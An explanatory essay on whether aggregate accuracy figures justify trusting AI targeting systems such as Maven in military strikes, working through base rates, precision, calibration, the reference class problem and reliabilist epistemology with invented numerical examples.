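# Aggregate performance statistics as grounds for trusting AI in military decisions

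## What an aggregate performance figure is and where commanders meet one

An aggregate performance statistic summarises how often a system was right or wrong over many cases. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images and other intelligence for possible targets, and officials and companies often defend these systems with such statistics.

Suppose a staff officer hears that an image-recognition system is right 90% of the time. The system has just flagged one building in a town as a weapons store, and the officer must recommend for or against a strike. The 90% figure comes from pictures of other buildings, which other people took and labelled months earlier. Does it give the officer a reason to believe that this building holds weapons? If so, what else would the officer need to know before acting? The answers depend largely on what kind of system flagged the building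 and what somebody counted to get 90%.

### Software that advises and weapons that act

The system in the example is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and makes recommendations to a person who decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts such software with autonomous weapons, which, once activated by a person, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it.

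The same machine can fall on either side of this line. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it on its own. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI that supports an attack sequence and AI that controls it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has assured senators that AI makes no lethal decisions, as Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

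Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that having a human somewhere in the process does not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement. A performance figure matters here because an officer may rely on it instead of examining the building.

Militaries used decision-support systems long before AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an engineer can check the program by checking the formula. An image-recognition system trained on labelled pictures contains no formula that a person could read and check, so its developers have to run it on many cases and count how often it is right.

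### From a goal to a strike

Targeting doctrines differ, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several into four phases. Commanders first set goals, and staffs then identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack. Forces carry out the mission, which includes identifying the target on the spot, and staffs then assess the result. The phases overlap and repeat. Soldiers often call the sequence from detecting a target to assessing the outcome the kill chain, a term explained in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of targeting, so much of the selection has happened before a commander sees anything to approve.

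Militaries make little use of AI to set goals, and Blanchard and Bruun judge that use to be more aspiration than fact. Staffs begin to use it seriously when they look for targets. Computer-vision models pick out vehicles, buildings and ships in satellite pictures and drone video. The best-known programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because people could not keep up with the footage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military, took over the image-recognition part in 2023.

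Other software combines those detections with radar, infrared, location data and intercepted messages. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such product, MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, in which vision models track objects, language models parse text, and users can write rules that trigger an alert. Officers see the results on the screen of the Maven Smart System, also built by Palantir, with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around no-strike zones.

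Systems also nominate and rank targets. The Israeli system Lavender reportedly identifies people as suspects when the pattern of their daily life correlates with that of other suspects. Maven recommends which aircraft or munition to assign to each target already on the screen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Large language models are the newest of these tools. Vendors advertise them for drafting briefings and reports, and one American start-up has offered a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target. Sources told Lyngaas that tools such as Anthropic's Claude also sifted data to flag potential targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

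These components fail in different ways. A vision model may miss a truck, a fusion program may link the wrong phone to a man, and a language model may put a false sentence into a plan. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. The same is true of praise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries chain several algorithms together and that the flaws of one feed into the next. If four components each worked correctly 90% of the time and failed independently, all four would work correctly only about 66% of the time. Real failures are not independent, and an analyst may catch some of them along the way, but the performance figure for one component is still not enough to determine the reliability of the whole chain.

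Commanders meet these systems on a very large scale. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites Pentagon officials as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign, or roughly 340 a day. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that in one exercise a targeting cell cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

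Tom's Hardware relays two more figures, a capacity of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and a cell of roughly 20 people matching the output of 2,000 in the Iraq war. The figures describe different things, but if a cell of 20 had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With so little time, a general assurance about the system becomes attractive, but these figures don't provide it because they measure only use and speed. The count of 13,000 targets struck doesn't show how many were correctly identified.

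### How a performance figure is made

Developers measure correctness with a labelled test set, a collection of cases, such as pictures, for which people have already recorded the right answer. Labelling is slow, and at a Defense Writers Group (2024) meeting with reporters, Whitworth called it an additional tax on his analysts' time. Developers train the system on most of the labelled pictures and hold the rest back. They then run it on the held-back pictures, compare its outputs with the labels, and count how many match.

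The table shows an invented test of the system in the example, on 1,000 pictures of buildings.

| | Labelled a weapons store | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the building | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| System does not flag it | 40 | 740 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the system's output was correct. Here that is 160 plus 740 out of 1,000, or 90%.
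- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system flags: 160 out of 200, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-targets that it correctly leaves unflagged: 740 out of 800, or 92.5%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real targets: 160 out of 220, or about 73%. (Soldiers also use the word for how closely a munition lands to its aim point, which is a different matter.)
- The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system looks at: 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

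A vendor could truthfully advertise this system with any of the first four percentages. "Right 90% of the time" is its accuracy, and most of its correct answers were the 740 ordinary buildings it didn't flag. Software that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate on this test but find no weapons. The officer's building was flagged, so it belongs in the top row, where the system was right 73% of the time.

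Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although each of the 60 false flags may lead to the bombing of a family and each of the 40 missed stores leaves the enemy with its weapons. The 73% precision holds only where one building in five is a weapons store. Where stores are rarer, precision falls even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Three numbers for one building

Next to the box around the building, the officer's screen may also show a confidence score, say 0.97, which indicates how sure the system is of that one output. The software computes the score from the picture and flags the building if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. A higher threshold usually means fewer false flags but more missed targets, so the counts in the table apply to only one threshold.

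The officer wants a figure about this building, and a confidence score does apply to a single output, but the grounds for trusting the score are still aggregate. A score of 0.97 means a 97% chance of being right only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the outputs with that score turn out to be right. Developers can establish this only by counting over many cases.

The officer needs to know the probability that this particular building is a weapons store. That probability depends on the system's flag and on everything else the officer knows, including how many such stores the enemy keeps in the district, an intercepted call about a delivery, and a report that a clinic moved in last week. Two officers with different information may reasonably arrive at different probabilities for the same building, even though the system's accuracy and the score on the screen are the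 same for both. A system with 90% accuracy can, without contradiction, give a score of 0.97 to a building that a well-informed officer thinks is more likely than not a clinic.

### Buying, fielding and acting

People also use performance figures for quite different kinds of decisions. An official buying a system wants to know which product makes the fewest errors. If the vendors have all run their products on the same suitable test set, the official can mostly tell from aggregate figures, because the buyer's results will depend on average performance over thousands of uses.

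Fielding the system for a type of mission requires more specific test results. A commander who plans to search a dense city with drone video needs figures from drone video of dense cities, with sensitivity and precision reported separately, to plan how many analysts must check the flags. In 2024 Whitworth announced a pilot scheme, mainly relevant at this level, that accredits imagery models after evaluating how a programme develops and tests them. He said that NGA would expect identifications made to its own levels of certainty to use an accredited model. Such accreditation permits use of the model for this work but adds no information about any particular building.

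An officer decides whether to act on a single output, and a case from 2019 shows that this decision can depend on something a test does not measure. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) describes the case, taking its account of Maven's role from Katrina Manson's book on the project. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account the software correctly detected a vehicle, but even a very good record of detecting vehicles is no evidence of whether the people inside are fighters.

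### Why armed forces want the figures

The military still has good reasons for wanting these figures. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that he wanted everyone to work to the same standards for accuracy and for distinction, the duty in the law of war to tell combatants from civilians. He said a wrong identification may end with an apology on behalf of the nation. Without a common test, a commander has only the vendor's word and the impressions of colleagues. A recorded test can also be repeated, so outsiders can audit it and users can notice when a model has got worse, for instance because an enemy has learned to confuse it.

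Human analysts make mistakes too, and usually nobody has counted them. If people and software label the same pictures, the software may turn out to miss less, in which case refusing to use it would also lead to deaths. NGA makes a similar claim on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, which credits Maven with improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. The page gives no figure and describes no test, so a reader cannot tell which humans the agency meant or under what conditions they worked.

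Performance figures also matter after a strike. In February 2026 an American strike hit an Iranian elementary school, and it remained unclear whether AI had played any role. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system involved. A test record would help them judge whether the staff had grounds to use such a system. They would still have to find out where the information about the school came from, and Lyngaas notes that the commander or the commander's advisers have to know this whether or not AI was used to produce the intelligence.

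## What an overall error rate implies for a single decision

In the staff officer's test, one building in five was a weapons store, and 73% of the system's flags were right. Real targets are often much rarer, and precision, the share of flags that are right, can then fall sharply while accuracy hardly changes.

### Rare targets and false flags

Suppose a drone system scans 10,000 vehicles on the roads of a province, and 100 of them are military. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the military vehicles and misses 10. Its specificity is 95%, so it leaves 9,405 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles unflagged and wrongly flags the other 495. Only 90 of the 585 flags the operators see are right, so the system's precision is about 15%, even though its accuracy is about 95%.

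Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer without a count of vehicles:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers, that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the system classifies a vehicle, the odds that it is military are 1 to 99. The system flags 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, so it is 18 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one, and a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99. The flag is quite strong evidence, but the probability that the vehicle was military was very low to begin with. The system is also good at ruling vehicles out, since only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged ones are military.

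The next table keeps the system the same and changes only the number of military vehicles.

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Flags | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling every vehicle civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 509 | 2% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 585 | 15% | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 67% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |

As military vehicles become more common, precision rises from 2% to 95% while accuracy falls by a couple of percentage points. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would think the system was getting slightly worse. Where 100 vehicles are military, a program that labeled every vehicle civilian would be 99% accurate, compared with 95% for the real detector.

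*Who Wrote This?* (2026) does almost the same calculation for software that detects AI-written essays. Among 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, the detector catches 95 and wrongly flags 495 human-written ones, so about 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right. The paper also warns that a detector whose confidence scores are well calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not be calibrated in a classroom where AI texts are rare. The 0.97 on the staff officer's screen may be miscalibrated for the same reason if the developers calibrated it on pictures in which weapons stores were much more common than they are in the town.

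The same arithmetic applies to human observers. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's 1999 book for CIA analysts, describes a US pilot who identifies an attacking jet at twilight as Cambodian. On a test with equal numbers of Cambodian and Vietnamese aircraft, he identified 80% correctly. But 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones. When he reports a Cambodian jet, he is therefore right 12 times in 29, or 41%. People commonly answer 80% because they ignore the base rate.

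Developers know the base rate in a test because they chose the pictures, but in the field someone has to estimate it from other intelligence, and it can be extremely low. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count for the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, when there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that American Patriot batteries might have had to counter. If a system mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

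Systems that screen people for suspicious patterns face this problem on a larger scale. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, such as places visited and calls made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one attribute by coincidence. The average innocent person therefore matches only five, but about 0.02% reach 15 by chance, or 226 people in a city of a million. If 100 fighters also lived in that city and the system found 90 of them, fewer than three in ten flags would be correct, despite a specificity of more than 99.9%. Pollanen's calculation treats the matches as independent. In practice, a man who visits one watched address probably visits others nearby, and such correlations increase the number of innocent people flagged.

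A commander can raise the base rate by limiting the system to a smaller set of vehicles, such as those leaving a known depot. A flag is then more likely to be correct, if the sensitivity and specificity measured on other vehicles still hold for these.

### Groups hidden inside an average

Even with the right base rate, a system may be much better at some kinds of case than at others. Suppose it is tested on 1,000 cases, 900 in open ground and 100 near civilian buildings. It gets 891 of the first group right (99%) and 59 of the second (59%). The total is 950, so the vendor can truthfully report an accuracy of 95%. But an officer looking at a truck parked beside an apartment block needs to know the system's local reliability, meaning how often it is right in similar cases, which here is 59%, not much better than chance.

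Trained models are prone to such unevenness because of how they learn. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, compare training to drawing a curve through a set of points. The curve stays close to the truth where the points are dense but can stray far from it where they are sparse. The model still produces answers in the sparse regions, and nothing marks them as baseless. If the developers had few pictures of trucks beside apartment blocks, the model's errors will probably cluster in scenes of that kind.

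Local customs can create such groups too, and an error rate averaged over many countries would hide them. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, points out that a system might treat digging along a road as a sign that insurgents are planting bombs, but in some countries road crews dig at night because it is cooler. It also notes that civilians in Gaza often change phone numbers because they lose their phones or their service, so a rule that treats a new number as suspicious would be wrong especially often there.

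The officer could instead use the error rate from cases like the one at hand, but every target resembles other cases in many ways. The truck is near civilian buildings, has a canvas cover, was filmed by a daylight camera, and is in a district that changed hands last month. Each feature puts it in a different group of cases. The system may have a different error rate for each group, and the officer needs one number. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases that supplies the error rate for a new case. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) traces the problem to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who asked for the probability that John Smith, aged 50, would die at 61. Smith belongs to many groups of men with different death rates.

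Base rates raise the same problem. In the CIA example, 85% is the share of Vietnamese jets among all fighters in the area. Their share among fighters that attack American aircraft would be more useful to the pilot, and it could be quite different.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed a practical rule. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* describes it as using the most specific class for which suitable statistics exist. The rule is sensible, but more specific classes soon contain too few cases. With 59 correct answers in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate in such cases runs from 49% to 69%. Suppose only four of those 100 cases were also at night and in rain, and the system got three of them right. The interval then runs from about 19% to 99%, which is too wide to be useful. The officer has to choose between a precise figure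 for cases that are only roughly similar and a very vague one for cases that are closely similar.

Reichenbach's rule also doesn't identify which class to use when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. If the system is right 98% of the time with the daylight camera and 59% of the time near civilian buildings, these two figures don't determine its rate for daylight pictures of trucks near civilian buildings, so somebody has to test that combination.

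Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, shows that the problem extends to confidence scores. She writes about the fairness of risk scores, where authors often argue that a score "means the same thing" for everyone if it is calibrated within each of a few chosen groups, such as races. Hu replies that each person also belongs to countless other groups, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within all of them. For any imperfect predictor, one can define a group that contains only the cases it gets wrong. Nobody could recognise that group before the outcomes are known, so an officer can't use it, but it shows that dividing cases into ever smaller groups doesn't by itself lead to the correct rate. Whoever applies a group's error rate to one person or one truck needs a reason for choosing that group. Closeness to civilian buildings is a good candidate for defining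 the group, because an officer can see it on the screen and it makes a large difference to the error rate.

The prediction for a single case also depends on the choice of model. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) links the reference class problem to predictive multiplicity, the machine-learning term for equally good models giving different answers about the same individual. If two models are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, they may disagree on as many as 100. If they disagree about this truck, their equal accuracy gives the officer no reason to prefer one to the other.

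Höltgen (2026) argues more generally, in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, that every probability depends on what the forecaster chose to look at, including the probability that a symmetrical die lands on six. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably by looking up how often women with her genetic mutation develop it. Other doctors might have put her in a different category and arrived at a different number. If Höltgen is right, there is no single true probability that the truck will be found, but some choices still give much better predictions than others. Philosophers also dispute whether the rate for any group, however well chosen, can justify a belief about one of its members.

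### Errors that add up and errors that come together

An error rate that is small for one output can become large for a task made up of many outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues give an example from industrial inspection, where a model is right about 95% of single images but a large item may need 30 images. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.95 to the 30th power, or 21.5%, so the chance of at least one error is 78.5%. They conclude that one should expect a wrong overall result at every use, which overstates their own figure, since about one item in five would be inspected without an error.

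The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one image doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. The paper doesn't state this assumption, and it is doubtful here because all 30 images of an item share the same lighting and camera. If the errors were instead perfectly correlated, the model would get all 30 images wrong for 5% of the items and all 30 right for the rest. The error rate per image would still be 5%, but the chance of at least one error per item would be 5% instead of 78.5%. On a real inspection line, that chance is somewhere between 5% and 78.5%.

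Whether errors are independent or share a cause matters for military planning. Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a day on a system's recommendation, and 5% of the recommendations are wrong. If the errors are independent, about five strikes go wrong on a typical day, and fewer than one day in 100 passes without an error, so investigators have a steady supply of mistakes to learn from. If all the errors instead have one cause, such as a faulty update to the coordinates in a database, all 100 strikes could be wrong on one day in 20 and correct on the rest. The average error rate is still 5%, but commanders may see weeks of perfect results before the disaster, and a human reviewer who checks each target against the same database won't catch the error.

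Pollanen gives the example of a large gathering that makes many people look suspicious at once, and argues that such shared causes raise the chance of at least one false alert. That is true only if the shared cause also raises each person's chance of a false alert. If that chance stays the same, a shared cause makes it less likely that any false alert occurs, but more likely that many occur at once.

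Errors accumulate along a chain of reasoning much as they do along a chain of software components, and people are bad at noticing it. Adding another plausible step makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to be true. Heuer's chapter gives the example of a forecast of three linked events, each 70% likely. The forecast is only about 34% likely to be right, but people tend to average the probabilities, which would give 70%.

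### How little a clean test proves

Even a test with no failures doesn't show that a system will never fail. Suppose a vendor's system passes 300 trials without a mistake. A system that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The real rate may be zero, but it may also be 0.9%, which would mean about 90 failures over 10,000 uses.

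If a system completes a run of trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, an approximation known as the rule of three. Testers would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show, at that confidence level, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

Even the 1% limit assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases in which people will use the system. Three hundred frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial than to 300. If only 10 of the 300 trials took place near civilian buildings, the test excludes only failure rates above about 26% there. Trials run before a database update also give no information about a shared fault that appears only after it.

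### How probable is probable enough

Even a trustworthy probability doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is military, given everything the officer knows. Let c be the cost of a wrongful strike and m the cost of leaving a real target alone. If the officer strikes, the strike is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If the officer holds fire, the expected cost is pm. Striking has the lower expected cost only if (1 − p)c is less than pm, which rearranges to

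p > c ÷ (c + m)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad. With no other evidence, a flag with a precision of 15% would justify a strike only if missing a target were at least 5.5 times as bad as hitting civilians by mistake. Someone might argue that this is true of a missile heading for a crowded base, but could hardly argue that it is true of a truck.

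The formula compares only striking and holding fire, but soldiers usually have other choices. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, by the military pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson, describes a hypothetical soldier whose small drone has found three men a kilometre away. The software estimates a 59% chance that they are hostile and offers to investigate further, pass the track to a larger aircraft, or arrange a strike. Suppose a wrongful strike does 100 units of harm and a missed enemy does 50, so that the threshold for striking is 67%. The expected harm is then 29.5 from holding fire and 41 from striking. If a closer look would settle the question, and the delay and exposure would add only 10 units of harm, looking is better than either. Eichler and Thompson suggest that the soldier could send the drone closer to check how the men are dressed, since the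 soldier may know how local fighters dress and the software lacks that information.

The formula also leaves out bystanders, because c includes only the harm from choosing the wrong target. If every strike at that place also does harm h to people nearby, the threshold rises to (c + h) ÷ (c + m). When h is greater than m, the threshold exceeds 100%, and even certainty about the target would not make the strike worthwhile.

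Someone also has to assign values to c and m, and these costs fall on different people. Villagers die in a wrongful strike, while the officer's own soldiers may die if an enemy escapes. Legal rules may forbid a strike regardless of the result. The value of p is also uncertain. If one reasonable reference class gives 59% and another gives 98%, and the threshold is 90%, the formula gives opposite answers, and the officer would do better to look for more evidence than to refine the calculation. The formula is most useful for exposing bad arguments. Anyone who proposes to strike on a 60% probability must believe that killing the wrong people is at most one and a half times as bad as letting a target go.

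### The case for following the average

Average error rates still matter for single decisions. Suppose the software is right in 95% of cases and a human analyst in 90%. Over 10,000 cases, the software makes 500 errors and the analyst 1,000. An analyst who overrules the software at every disagreement, out of a general distrust of machines, doubles the number of errors. When the question has only two answers, overruling the software reduces errors only if the software is wrong in more than half of the cases where the analyst overrules it.

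That is a demanding standard. In the hidden-group example the software was right in 59% of cases near civilian buildings, so an officer who reversed its answer there would make 59 errors per hundred instead of 41. The officer needs a source more accurate than the software, and for some cases the analyst may be one. If the analyst is right 90% of the time everywhere, the analyst alone makes 100 errors in the 1,000 cases and the software alone makes 50. An officer who follows the software in open ground and the analyst near civilian buildings makes 19. Case-level evidence, meaning information about the particular target beyond the system's overall record, allows the officer to do this. Here that evidence is the sight of an apartment block, together with separate test results for such places.

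Counting errors isn't enough, as the program that calls every vehicle civilian shows, because the cost of each error also matters. Höltgen works out when a policy of minimising expected cost produces the lowest total cost over a finite number of decisions. His central idea is that someone can use calibrated predictions to work out how many events will occur, but not which ones. That is enough for a gambler, because every win on a given bet pays the same. For decisions with unequal stakes, Höltgen proves that the expected total cost equals the actual total if the predictions are calibrated separately within each set of cases that have the same stakes. If they are approximately calibrated, the expected total is approximately right.

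A score that is calibrated overall can still be unreliable for a particular group of targets. Suppose a system gives 1,000 vehicles a score of 0.9 and 900 of them are military, so the score is calibrated overall. Of the 900 vehicles in open ground, 864 are military, but of the 100 near homes, only 36 are. Count a wrongful strike as 1 unit of harm in open ground and 20 near homes, where it kills more people. A planner who trusts the score everywhere and strikes all 1,000 vehicles expects 90 wrongful strikes in open ground and 10 near homes, for a total harm of 290. The actual numbers are 36 and 64, for a total of 1,316. The score is least reliable where mistakes do the most harm, which could easily happen in practice if developers have fewer pictures from crowded places.

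To rely on its averages near homes, a force has to count outcomes there separately. With only 100 such cases, the error rate it finds will be uncertain by nearly ten percentage points in either direction.

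## Whether a reliable system justifies belief in one of its outputs

With enough recorded outcomes, a force could learn how often its system's flags near homes are correct. An officer who knows that nine in ten are correct might still wonder whether that is a good enough reason to believe that a particular truck is military. Philosophers who study knowledge have asked when a reliable source justifies a belief, and philosophers of law have asked when a high probability is enough to hold a person responsible. Their answers partly conflict.

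### Beliefs and the processes that produce them

Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) was the first statement of the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). One traditional view is that a person with a justified belief can state reasons for it. Goldman did not assume this and looked at what caused the belief. In one of his examples, a man called Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson could not have been wrong, since mathematical truths are necessary, but his belief isn't justified because he arrived at it in a bad way.

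The theory suits people who use AI. An image-recognition model may have millions of parameters, and no officer can work out from them why it flagged a building. If process reliabilism is right, the officer doesn't have to. Believing the flag is justified if believing such flags mostly leads to the truth. (A strike may still require much more than a justified belief.)

It is unclear which flags count as "such flags", because any belief results from many processes at once, some broad and some narrow. The generality problem is the question of which process counts. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of the belief that one is looking at a computer, which comes from visual perception, from visual perception under favourable conditions, and from visual perception under favourable conditions at this very place and time. In the earlier example of a system with an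 uneven record, trusting its outputs in general was right 95% of the time, and trusting them near civilian buildings was right 59% of the time. Trusting the output that appeared at 10:14 this morning happens only once, so that process is either 100% or 0% reliable.

The generality problem resembles the reference class problem, but it is more serious for reliabilism. A poor reference class leads to a poor forecast, but reliabilists don't yet have a theory of justification if they can't say which process counts. Conee and Feldman (1998) insisted that any solution must be principled. With so many processes available, people can easily pick, case by case, the one whose reliability fits the verdict they already favour, and a vendor and a critic could both do this with the same flag.

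### Reliable over which inputs?

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, uses an AI example to work out an answer to the title's question. He imagines a user who can't see a picture and has only a program's classification of it as containing a dog. She knows that the developers tested the program and found it accurate, but nothing else about it. He asks whether she is justified in believing that there is a dog in the picture.

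The developers' figure comes from a fairly small set of pictures, so one might want to know how the program does on all possible inputs. Buijsman argues that virtually every trained model is unreliable by that measure. A large share of possible images are nonsense, such as static, and models usually have no label for nonsense. Tiny changes to an ordinary picture can make a model label a bus as an ostrich. Realistic pictures also cause errors, and he cites a 2019 experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues rotated vehicles into unusual positions. The model mislabelled 97% of the possible poses, including an overturned school bus that it labelled a snowplough. Models can also fail because the world changes, as programs that forecast demand for goods did when the pandemic changed what people bought.

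Buijsman's next premise is that people nevertheless get justified beliefs from such models, which guide cars rather well on highways and can beat people at pricing the types of house they were trained on. It follows that justification can't require reliability over all possible inputs, and that one should measure reliability over a smaller range. He supports the premise mostly with examples like these, and a sceptic could respond that nobody is justified in believing a bare output.

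One could also explain the examples by defining the process more narrowly, as "trusting the program about upright vehicles in daylight". Buijsman thinks this fails. Most theories distinguish processes by what happens in the believer's mind, which is the same every time, because she reads the output and believes it. Theorists could instead divide processes by everything that affects accuracy, but then they could keep dividing until each process produced only true beliefs or only false ones. Every true belief would then count as justified, even a lucky one, such as the right answer to 2 × 2 from someone who added when she should have multiplied.

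Buijsman keeps the process broad but counts successes only over a limited set of cases. The cases must be similar in content. To assess the output "hammer", one counts the cases in which the program outputs "hammer" and those in which there really is a hammer, because models are much better at recognizing some objects than others. The inputs must also be similar to the actual one by some measure of distance. Finally, the program's success in this range must not be an accident, and training on such cases is one way to ensure that. Buijsman applies this to software that classifies faces by gender, which was about 99% accurate for white men and only 65% accurate for the group on which it did worst. A user can be justified in believing its output about a white man's face but not about a face from that group.

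The rule about content gives an odd result for the staff officer. In the invented test of 1,000 buildings, the cases with the relevant content are the 220 flags and the 40 missed stores. The system got 160 of these 260 cases right, or 62%, which is a fair measure of how well it recognises weapons stores. But the officer already knows that the system flagged this building, so the 40 misses have no bearing on whether the flag is right, and precision among similar buildings is more useful.

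It is harder to say which inputs count as similar. Two pictures that differ by one pixel can get different labels, and two pictures of the same truck from different angles may differ in almost every pixel. Buijsman says that the changes considered should be plausible and their range reasonably large but not too large, which he admits is a balancing act. The choice that made the generality problem hard therefore remains, but he has constrained it, because whoever sets the range has to do so by comparing inputs, before looking at which of them the system got right.

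### The officer who cannot tell

Two officers might each see a yellow box with a score of 0.97, one over a building much like thousands in the training set and the other over a type of roof that the developers never photographed. Both officers reason in the same way. On Buijsman's view, the officer looking at the familiar building may be justified and the other is not, though neither can tell which position they are in. He accepts this kind of result. He holds that a person whose source is unreliable in the case at hand may be blameless, and that trusting the source may even be the only rational thing to do, but that the belief still lacks justification.

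This definition of justification is coherent, but it doesn't help an officer decide what to believe. Relying on intuition may make matters worse. Buijsman cites research on predicting house prices, in which users who didn't know how AI works relied on a model more for unfamiliar types of house, where it did worse. If a force wants its officers to have grounds they can check, someone has to record which kinds of scene the tests covered, tell the officers, and warn them when a new picture falls outside that range. The officer then has to compare the scene with the record, which takes time and requires access to the picture.

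### Evidence from outside the software

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, considers how anyone could establish that a system is reliable when its inner workings are obscure. He defends computational reliabilism, according to which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Up to this point it is process reliabilism applied to software. Durán adds a list of reliability indicators, which are signs of reliability that people can examine without tracing how the algorithm reached its output. He sorts them into three types:

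- Technical performance covers test accuracy, but also how developers collected the data and handled errors.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers whether the software rests on sound concepts and theories and whether people with expert knowledge helped to build it.
- The social construction of reliability covers debate, testing and replication by wider communities, which may accept or reject the algorithm.

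He compares this to the microscope. People trust microscopes because their makers used the laws of optics, their users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject what the users report.

Durán's main example shows why the technical indicators aren't enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people wanted for or convicted of crimes from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a common measure, which Durán reads as being right about 95% of the time, though the measure is actually the chance that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result didn't come just from memorising. Durán still denies that anyone may conclude from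 a face that the person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no body of knowledge connects it to the distance between a person's eyes.

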